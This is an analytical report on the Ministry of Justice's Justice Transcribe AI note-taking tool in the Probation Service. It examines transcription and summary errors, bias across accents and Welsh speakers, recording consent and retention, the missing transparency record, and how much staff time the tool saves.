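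*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that one social worker found the software had recorded suicidal thoughts when the client had "at no point" mentioned any. The social worker caught the error before it reached the case note, but other errors got through. An interviewee described a child's file that contained wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Some drafts included gibberish, and several social workers found the style too formal and less person-centred.

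A false record of suicidal thoughts would be at least as serious in a probation file. It could lead to an unnecessary call to the police or a mental health team, and a later reader might treat the thoughts as part of the person's history. The summary's formal style also matters, though less urgently. If it turns "I was gutted" into "he expressed disappointment", a later reader loses some evidence of how strongly the man felt.

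Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice*, an article about the research, that some of the social workers spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. She adds that councils lack detailed information on how the available tools compare on accuracy or bias. She is particularly concerned about slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which an individual social worker may find harder to spot than a false statement. Calling a woman "emotional" or a man "frustrated" might be defensible in any one summary. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of notes, which no individual officer can do.

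Interviews can show that these errors happen and sometimes reach official files, but not how often. The social workers could describe only the errors they or their colleagues had noticed, and most were enthusiastic about the tools. Parker also accepts that, with responsible use, AI notes may be as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. That is quite possible in probation, where an officer writing up the day's tenth appointment from memory will also forget things and mix people up. A fair test therefore has to compare AI-assisted notes with notes written without AI, and check both against what people said.

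### Accuracy for different voices

The Ministry of Justice does not appear to have published an error rate for Justice Transcribe's transcripts or summaries. The user ratings are no substitute, because an officer can be satisfied with a note that contains an error she hasn't noticed.

Even a good average could hide poor results for some people. Suppose the recogniser has a word error rate of 4% for nine speakers in ten and 14% for the tenth:

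0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

The error rate averages a seemingly respectable 5% but varies widely between people. The transcript of a 4,000-word meeting would contain 160 errors for most people and 560 for the worst-affected tenth, whose officers would have far more to correct.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found gaps of this size in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested speech recognisers from five American companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures don't indicate how accurate Justice Transcribe is. But the study shows that a product can be on sale and widely used while working much worse for one group.

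British evidence suggests that the word error rate can hide how serious the errors are. The linguist Lauren Harrington told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that she had spent five years studying transcripts in the criminal justice system, including software transcripts of police interviews. In a 2023 study of three commercial speech recognisers, she compared speakers of standard southern English with speakers from West Yorkshire. Accent did not significantly affect the word error rate, but the software made more potentially damaging errors for the Yorkshire speakers. A test of Justice Transcribe therefore has to count both the total number of errors and the number that change the meaning.

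Welsh is a particular concern because HMPPS piloted AI transcription in Wales, where some people speak Welsh with their officer or switch between Welsh and English in one sentence. A speech recogniser set up for English will tend to turn Welsh into similar-sounding English words. The Ministry of Justice does not mention Welsh, accents or speech impairments in its Action Plan Explorer account of the tool. HMPPS may have tested the tool on all three internally, and officers in Wales would soon have noticed if it produced nonsense.

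Some speech recognisers invent sentences during silences, which may affect people with speech impairments more than others. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes invented text. In one case it added that people a speaker had mentioned "were Black", and in another it made up a medicine. Justice Transcribe may use another recogniser or a much newer one. If it has the same fault, people who stammer or speak slowly after a stroke would be at greater risk because they pause more, as would someone who falls silent before answering a painful question.

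HMPPS could test for serious errors without an enormous study. If reviewers compare a random sample of notes with the recordings and find no serious error, a simple approximation gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level:

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of notes checked

After 300 clean notes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 2.7 million notes a year is still 27,000. The calculation also applies only to the group sampled, so 300 clean notes from English speakers in Kent can't be used to estimate the error rate for Welsh speakers in Gwynedd. HMPPS would need a separate sample for each group it was worried about.

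### The right to record, and the choice to refuse

In its general privacy notice for people on probation, HMPPS names the MoJ as the data controller, the body legally responsible for their personal information. HMPPS says it needs the information for functions such as carrying out court sentences. Its older *NPS Privacy Notice*, which dates from the time of the National Probation Service, adds that staff use the information to help make decisions about the person. The older notice lists the types of data, including names, ethnic origin and licence conditions, but does not mention recordings.

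The lawful basis for recording is probably HMPPS's public task of supervising people. The Data Protection Act 2018 has separate rules for public bodies that carry out criminal penalties, which allow them to process personal data without consent where necessary for their task. Consent would be a weak basis because someone who believes that his officer can send him back to prison is hardly free to refuse.

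The law is stricter about sensitive information such as health, ethnicity or sexuality, which comes up in many supervision meetings. Where HMPPS relies on its task rather than consent to justify processing this information, the processing must be strictly necessary. HMPPS can easily argue that it needs a note of the meeting, but a complete recording is harder to justify, since officers managed without one for over a century. HMPPS could reply that the recording makes the note more accurate and, if true, that it deletes the audio once the note is finished. The need to weigh these points is a good reason for HMPPS to publish the assessment in which it did so.

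The Ministry does not state in the Explorer or on its pilot page whether a person can refuse to have a meeting recorded, though HMPPS may have given officers a rule that it has not published. Ryan's licence requires him to attend appointments. An officer who treated his objection to being recorded as a failure to comply would be punishing him for something the licence does not clearly require. The safest rule would let him refuse without giving a reason, and the officer would then take notes by hand and note the refusal neutrally.

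Some people will have strong reasons to object to being recorded. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that recording can be difficult for people with certain health conditions or bad experiences such as police interviews, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. Most people on probation have been through a police interview, which was recorded to collect evidence against them. They need to know before a probation conversation starts whether its recording could be used the same way. Official accounts of Justice Transcribe quote staff at length but do not include the views of people on probation.

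Kelly has an interest too, because Ryan may describe her drinking, her new partner or her children, and she will not know that a recording exists. Handwritten notes also contain information about other people, but an officer normally writes down only what matters, whereas a recording includes everything said.

### How long to keep the recording, and who can use it

In the Explorer, the Ministry does not give a retention period for Justice Transcribe's audio or transcripts. The period matters because the recording is often the only way to settle a dispute about what somebody said. Hilborne reports that some tools used in social work delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE calls this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards, because a parent who denies making a statement in a care case would have no recording to point to. She adds that someone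 could falsely dispute an accurate note, knowing that nobody could prove them wrong.

Ryan would have the same problem. His officer approved the wrong note, the risk review was six weeks later and the recall followed. A 30-day limit would have removed the evidence before he knew he needed it.

Storage is a minor obstacle. If 2.7 million meetings lasted half an hour each, uncompressed speech audio would take up about 155 terabytes a year, which a few dozen ordinary hard drives could hold. The contents of the files are a greater problem, because a leak would expose confessions, medical histories and victims' addresses in people's own voices. Everyone in the meeting may also speak less freely if the recording will be kept for years.

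HMPPS could delete most recordings after the next appointment, once the person has had a chance to correct the note, and keep those of meetings that led to a warning, a breach or a change in the risk assessment until any challenge was over. This would have preserved Ryan's recording only if his first officer had noticed the apparent breach. Keeping every recording for longer, perhaps six months, would be safer for people in his position. Both options carry some risk, and people on probation should know which one HMPPS has chosen.

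Access needs similar limits. A colleague taking over the case needs the approved note but would seldom need to listen to the meeting. The software should log each time someone opens a recording, as in the courts. People on probation can ask for the information HMPPS holds about them, although the law allows HMPPS to withhold some of it, for instance to protect another person. They can also ask for corrections, but this helps only those who find out what is in their file.

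McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn of "function creep", in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another, such as policing or immigration enforcement. A person who suspects that immigration officers might read the transcript will probably stop talking about where he is living. Some reuse is more benign. Ministry of Justice analysts already have a tool called Laurium, which extracts structured information from free text, including case notes, and the Ministry says this has supported policy on subjects such as drug recovery wings and children on remand.

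AI-drafted notes could also mislead researchers. If Justice Transcribe routinely ends notes with a reminder about licence conditions, an analyst might wrongly conclude that officers began giving many more reminders in 2026. Marking which notes began as AI drafts would let analysts check for this. HMPPS should also state whether it or its suppliers may use recordings to train or test models, because people who accept being recorded to help with note-taking may not expect that use.

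### The missing transparency record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is meant to answer many of these questions. It requires government departments, including the MoJ, to publish a record for each tool they use that falls within its scope. A full record covers how the tool works, which data and models it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the department has identified.

On 13 November 2026, when Justice Transcribe had been in use for 13 months, the Ministry of Justice still listed its record as in progress, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. Seven other entries in the Explorer have the same status, including the courts pilot and Judicial Transcribe, so the delay is not unique to this tool. The Ministry may be waiting for security or legal approval. But a record is most useful before a national rollout, when outsiders can still point out problems while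 they are easy to fix.

The Ministry should also define the transcript's official status. A minister has told Parliament that any wider use of AI transcripts in the courts would require human review and a defined evidential status, according to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings*. Probation needs the same clarity because, if Ryan's approved note and his transcript disagree, the person deciding on his recall has to know which one is the official record and when to check the audio.

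### The case for a published checklist

In their July 2026 paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues propose a responsible-AI checklist specifically for probation. They model it on the checklist the National Police Chiefs' Council introduced in 2025, which covers legality, ethics, risk and accountability. They argue that probation cannot simply copy the police version, because police mostly use AI for intelligence and detection, while AI in probation could shape a person's supervision and liberty for years.

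HMPPS would have to complete the checklist before adopting a tool, keep it up to date while the tool was in use and publish it. The checklist would also provide for withdrawing a tool that caused harm. Publication would let a defence lawyer or a person on probation see what HMPPS had tested. It would also protect officers, who could point out that HMPPS knew about a common software error instead of taking all the blame for filing it.

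The Ministry does not appear to have replied publicly to the proposal. It generally answers concerns about errors by saying that a qualified person reviews the output. This is a safeguard, because the officer was at the meeting and will often recognise a false sentence. But the officer cannot tell whether the tool works worse for Welsh speakers, what a supplier does with the audio or whether a recent update introduced a new kind of error, and only HMPPS can find out.

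Some people inside the Ministry seem to agree that review is not enough. Phil Brown, a fellow of the Justice AI Unit, writes in *What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean* that the aim should be to design systems that support human judgement, instead of putting people "in the loop" of automated ones. Contributors to *Probation Quarterly* (2026), the journal of the Probation Institute, a professional body, take a similar line, though they don't write on the Institute's behalf. Melissa Hamilton argues for balancing innovation with fairness, accountability and professional judgement, while Andrew Wood considers how AI can support practice and preserve human judgement.

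The best objection to a checklist is that probation already has too many forms. HMPPS must assess the data protection risks and publish a transparency record, and staff could end up copying the same answers into a third document. A checklist would be worth the extra work if it could stop the tool from being used, for example by requiring HMPPS to suspend a new version of the model if serious errors exceeded a set rate in any group of speakers. A transparency record describes a tool but does not set a point at which the department must withdraw it.

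Somebody outside HMPPS also has to check the answers. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Digital Transformation Strategy 2026-2028*, published in September, includes plans to build the knowledge to inspect services that use generative AI. Inspectors will need that knowledge soon, because they judge officers' work partly from the case file, and a fluent AI draft can make a poor meeting look well run. They could judge both the officer and the tool by comparing a sample of notes with the recordings, but only if HMPPS still has the audio.

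## What the saved time can do for supervision

When HMPPS gave its officers Justice Transcribe, the Probation Service was short of thousands of staff. The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that HMPPS expected a shortfall in sentence management equivalent to about 3,150 full-time staff in 2026-27, out of roughly 15,000 needed. That forecast already allowed for recruitment and for schemes that reduce supervision for some people, so HMPPS has to close the remaining gap mainly by cutting work. Justice Transcribe is one way it is doing this.

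### How short of staff the service is

HMPPS discovered the size of the gap when it timed its staff's tasks again. Jim Barton, the HMPPS director in charge of the reform programme, told the Public Accounts Committee on 1 December 2025 that the previous timings dated from 2008 or 2009. The new timings suggested that sentence management had been running with about half the staff it needed. The new timings may still be too low, because HMPPS shortened some of the times that staff reported. Using the reported times would add about 1,500 people to the gap.

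The shortage affected results. HMPPS met seven of its 27 performance targets (26%) in 2024-25, compared with half in the first nine months after the 2021 reorganisation. The inspectors' figure for adequate risk assessments was similarly low, at 28%. The total caseload had barely changed since 2021, but the cases had become harder. Among people supervised in the community, the share at high or very high risk of causing serious harm rose from 12% in June 2021 to 22% in December 2024. Only qualified Probation Officers can take those cases, and the service was 1,479 officers short of its target.

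More recent evidence is mixed. Kim Thornden-Edwards, the chief probation officer, told the committee that six of the 12 regions had improved their risk assessment and planning over the past year, and ten had improved their risk management. But HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026), published in September, still described public protection work as too variable and, in too many cases, below the standard needed to keep people safe. On the web page for its December 2026 overview of the department, the National Audit Office lists demand exceeding capacity in probation among the principal risks, but it gives no updated figures for the caseload or the staffing gap. The 26% will be hard to update because HMPPS planned to move to a smaller set of priority measures in April 2026.

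Demand is also rising. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, more people will serve more of their sentence, or all of it, in the community. Barton told the committee that the changes would add work for about 1,250 FTE and remove work for about 750, a net increase of 500 that he said HMPPS had already included in its modelling. The government plans to recruit 1,300 trainee probation officers in 2026-27, on top of 2,300 pledged since 2024, according to Morning Star's *Ministers urged to prioritise probation workloads as new recruitment drive announced*. Training takes up to 27 months, so many of the recruits will not qualify until 2028 or 2029.

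The union Napo said in August that the crisis in the Probation Service was worse than the one in prisons and that the government's early-release plans depended on probation officers (Civil Service World, *Probation Service crisis is ‘worse than prisons’, union warns*, 2026).

### What 450,000 hours amount to

Divided among the tool's 12,000 users, HMPPS's forecast comes to about one working week each:

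450,000 ÷ 12,000 = 37.5 hours a year

Over the 43 or so weeks a full-time officer works each year, the saving averages about 52 minutes a week, or ten minutes a day. Some of those users work outside sentence management, but the forecast covers only sentence management. HMPPS's figures imply that it will have about 11,850 FTE there in 2026-27 (the 15,000 it needs less the gap), so dividing the saved hours among them would give almost the same average.

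Converting the hours into staff requires an assumption about how long a full-time employee works in a year. A year has about 260 weekdays. Subtracting 33 for annual leave and public holidays and ten for sickness leaves 217 days, and at 7.4 hours a day that is about 1,600 hours:

450,000 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 280 FTE

This is about 9% of the 3,150 gap. The leave, sickness and daily hours are round assumptions, but changing them makes little difference.

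| Assumption | Equivalent staff | Share of the 3,150 gap |
|---|---|---|
| No sickness (1,680 hours a year) | 268 FTE | 8.5% |
| Ten days' sickness (about 1,600 hours) | 280 FTE | 8.9% |
| Ten days' sickness and eight days' training (about 1,550 hours) | 291 FTE | 9.2% |
| Ten days' sickness, with five minutes saved per meeting instead of ten | 140 FTE | 4.4% |

The saving per meeting matters far more than the working hours.

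A tool that does the work of 280 people is worth having, especially as nobody has to recruit or train them. But it would cover only a little more than half of the extra work from the Sentencing Act. If the staff's timings are right and the shortfall is nearer 4,650 people, the tool would close 6% of it.

Barton said that roughly a third of the workload reduction should come from digital tools, a third from simpler processes and a third from policy changes. A third of the 3,150 FTE gap is 1,050 FTE, so Justice Transcribe's 280 FTE would be about a quarter of the digital share. He also mentioned a smaller "residual" gap of 1,950 that HMPPS still had to find ways to close. He didn't say whether the measures already planned included Justice Transcribe, so subtracting its 280 FTE from the 1,950 could count the saving twice.

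### What the witnesses told Parliament

Jo Farrar, the Ministry of Justice's permanent secretary, gave the committee a much larger figure. She said probation officers she met in Chatham had told her "anecdotally" that the tool saved them up to a day a week. Their biggest concern was that she would take it away.

Saving a day a week adds up to about 320 hours a year, more than eight times the forecast average. At ten minutes saved per meeting, an officer would have to record 44 meetings a week to save that much. An officer with 15 meetings a week would have to save half an hour on each, which is possible for someone who used to write long notes but very unlikely to be typical. Farrar did say "up to", and the officers' fear of losing the tool is good evidence that they valued it.

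Members were more interested in whether the whole programme would free enough time. Clive Betts, the deputy chair, asked what the right caseload was for an officer. Barton answered that with Justice Transcribe and other improvements in place, it was "arguable that probation staff could manage a higher caseload" than would be safe today. Farrar later said officers might manage a "slightly higher" one.

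Using the saved time to take on more cases is reasonable when there are too few officers, but it conflicts with the promise of more time for each person. If an officer saves 52 minutes a week and takes on another case that needs 52 minutes, her existing cases get no extra time. The Probation Service may still be better off, because she now supervises a person who might otherwise have waited. HMPPS can count the same hours towards the staffing gap or towards better supervision than it had planned, but not both.

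In its report of 4 February, the committee said it was "not satisfied" that even a successful programme would free enough capacity to improve performance, according to *The probation service is teetering on the brink* (Webster, 2026). It also wanted staff to have enough spare time to learn. The programme includes more than 30 digital initiatives, and the committee warned that so much change could put pressure on overworked staff.

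In its *Treasury Minutes*, the formal reply to the Public Accounts Committee, the UK government said that the programme was "already delivering" against its 25% workload target. It cited the national rollout of Justice Transcribe, which shows only that staff have the tool. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, responded in May in the *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice* (2026) that the government had not said in its reply when workloads would become acceptable, particularly in London.

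### Where the minutes can go

Officers save time in intervals of about ten minutes between appointments. An officer whose 11 o'clock meeting ends at 11.40 and whose next starts at noon may now finish her note with ten minutes to spare. That is long enough to return a call from a hostel or take a short break, but not to visit someone at home. A 45-minute meeting would take up most of the time she saves in a week, and she would have to rearrange her diary to free that time in a single block.

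Officers may use much of the saved time for work they already do unpaid. Probation Officers averaged 118% of their capacity in figures up to April 2024, and in July 2025 ten of the 12 regions still exceeded 100%. Saving 52 minutes in a 37-hour week would reduce an officer's workload from 118% of capacity to just under 116%. An officer who used to finish her notes at home will probably stop work a little earlier rather than spend more time with the people she supervises.

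She is entitled to that time, and it may help people on probation indirectly. James McEwen, the head of HMPPS, told the committee that a high proportion of absent staff were off with mental health problems, partly because of their workloads. He said 6% of Probation Officers leave each year, which is about 340 people. If one in ten of them stayed because they had less work to do in the evenings, the service would keep 34 trained officers a year. That benefit would not appear in any count of hours spent with people on probation.

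New paperwork can also use up the saved time. Tristan Osborne, a member of the committee, quoted the audit's finding that HMPPS had considered around 100 national changes to probation processes in 2023-24. HMPPS estimated that practitioners would need a week to read the guides to these changes, which would cancel a year's average saving from Justice Transcribe. HMPPS now screens proposed changes centrally and freezes them during two periods each year, and this may protect officers' time as effectively as the software does.

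Shared equally among the 166,853 people supervised in the community, 450,000 hours would give each person about 13 minutes more a month. Concentrated on the 36,413 whom probation rated as high or very high risk, they would give each person about an hour more a month, enough for an extra meeting. But savings do not transfer easily between staff grades. A Probation Service Officer who saves time on low-risk cases can't take over a high-risk one. She could take some medium-risk cases from a Probation Officer, who would then have more time for high-risk cases, but a manager has to arrange the swap.

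The saved time could benefit the Treasury instead. The Ministry has to save £356 million over the spending review period, partly through digital reform. If it leaves posts empty and counts the saved hours towards that target, officers will not have that time for supervision.

### Time does not replace skill

In March 2025, 38% of probation staff had four years' experience or less, up from 28% four years earlier. The inspectorate's September findings suggest how this inexperience affects supervision. Inspectors found that officers did not consistently show the curiosity, analytical thinking or confidence needed to understand and manage risk, and relied too much on procedure. They missed patterns of harmful behaviour and chances to protect children and victims. The inspectors did not blame frontline staff, who were generally trying their best.

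Suppose a man with a history of domestic abuse mentions to his probation officer that he has been helping his new girlfriend get her kids to school. An experienced officer will ask who the girlfriend is, how old the children are and whether he stays overnight, then contact children's services. A less experienced one may say "that's nice" and move on to his job search. Justice Transcribe can produce an accurate note of either conversation, but the second note will lack the useful answers because the officer didn't ask the questions. Having ten spare minutes afterwards will help only if she realises what she missed.

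Training is therefore one of the better uses of the saved time. HMPPS's staffing model allows qualified staff eight days a year for learning, but the government accepts that workloads prevent some staff from using them. The average saving of 37.5 hours is about five days, more than half of that allowance. An internal review said that HMPPS would need to free up more capacity for learning. Barton disagreed that the allowance was too small, and told the committee that staff "just cannot do it at the moment because they are too busy". Officers need the time in whole days, so managers would have to arrange cover for their appointments.

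### What managers can do and measure

The National Audit Office's 2025 audit recommended that HMPPS leave enough spare capacity to improve quality. A manager therefore first has to decide how to use the saved time. On the forecast, a team of ten officers would save about 375 hours a year. If nobody decides how to use those hours, they will go to whatever is most urgent each day. The manager could group appointments so that the saved minutes form longer blocks, and protect an hour a week for home visits or for discussing a difficult case with a colleague. Officers should help choose, since they know which work they have been leaving undone.

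HMPPS should also measure how much time officers save before it changes its new workload data. It has built a dataset of about 7,000 activities, each with a typical time supplied by frontline staff, and says it updates the times whenever a process changes. Suppose it cuts ten minutes from the time for writing a note, but officers save only five. An officer with 225 recorded meetings a year would appear to have 37.5 hours to spare, when she has fewer than 19. If managers use the data to allocate cases, the overestimate will increase her workload.

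To find out where the time went, managers have to look at several figures together.

| Where the time went | What should change |
|---|---|
| More supervision | Longer or more frequent meetings, with the same caseload |
| Less unpaid overtime | Officers finish earlier, while contact with people on probation stays the same |
| Higher caseloads | Each officer supervises more people, who get no more time each |
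| Training | Officers use more of their eight days |
| Checking drafts or other paperwork | None of the above |

Contact hours alone would mislead a manager, because an officer with a larger caseload will hold more meetings even if she sees each person less. Reoffending is the result that matters most, and the Ministry estimates that it costs society £20.9 billion a year. But the government told the committee that linking changes in reoffending to any one initiative is very challenging, because so much is changing nationally and there is no robust comparison group. The effect of an extra 13 minutes a month would be especially hard to detect. Managers can learn sooner whether high-risk people are getting more of an officer's time, and whether inspectors think the officer uses it well.

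### Whether less note-taking improves the relationship

Officers may pay closer attention during a meeting because they don't have to write, and they may have more time for people afterwards. Even if checking the draft took as long as writing the note, the closer attention might still help officers do their jobs better.

Staff accounts support the first. The Chatham officers told Farrar they could keep proper eye contact and engagement with the people they supervised, and other officers have said the same. These accounts are plausible, because a man describing his brother's death will notice if his officer is typing.

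McClory-Tiarks and colleagues question the 2025 Independent Sentencing Review's assumption that AI note-taking will lead to better relationships. They suggest that writing notes by hand may engage officers more with the person and help them build a relationship. An officer who stops to ask how to spell a daughter's name, then writes it down, shows that she means to remember it. Writing also makes her decide what matters while she can still ask about it. The researchers offer this benefit of handwriting as a possibility and cite no study of probation meetings. The officers' accounts are therefore the stronger evidence for now, though they give only the officers' view.

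The people Nacro interviewed about their own supervision valued officers who were honest, listened, had good people skills, and were caring and non-judgemental. Justice Transcribe could help officers listen, but it is less likely to make them kinder or more honest.

Justice Transcribe could also make trust harder to build. Nacro reports that the increase in recalls has affected people's relationships with their officers. The committee heard that 13,583 recalled prisoners made up 15% of the prison population, and that their number had risen by 49% since June 2021. Someone who fears recall may welcome his officer's full attention but still say less because a device is recording him. The officer could think the meeting had gone well because she can't know what he decided not to mention.

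HMPPS could find out by running a trial that compares meetings with and without the tool, and asking both officers and people on probation about them. After each meeting, a researcher could ask the person on probation whether the officer had listened, and whether there was anything they had wanted to say but didn't. The answers would have to be confidential, because few people will criticise an officer who can start the process of sending them back to prison.
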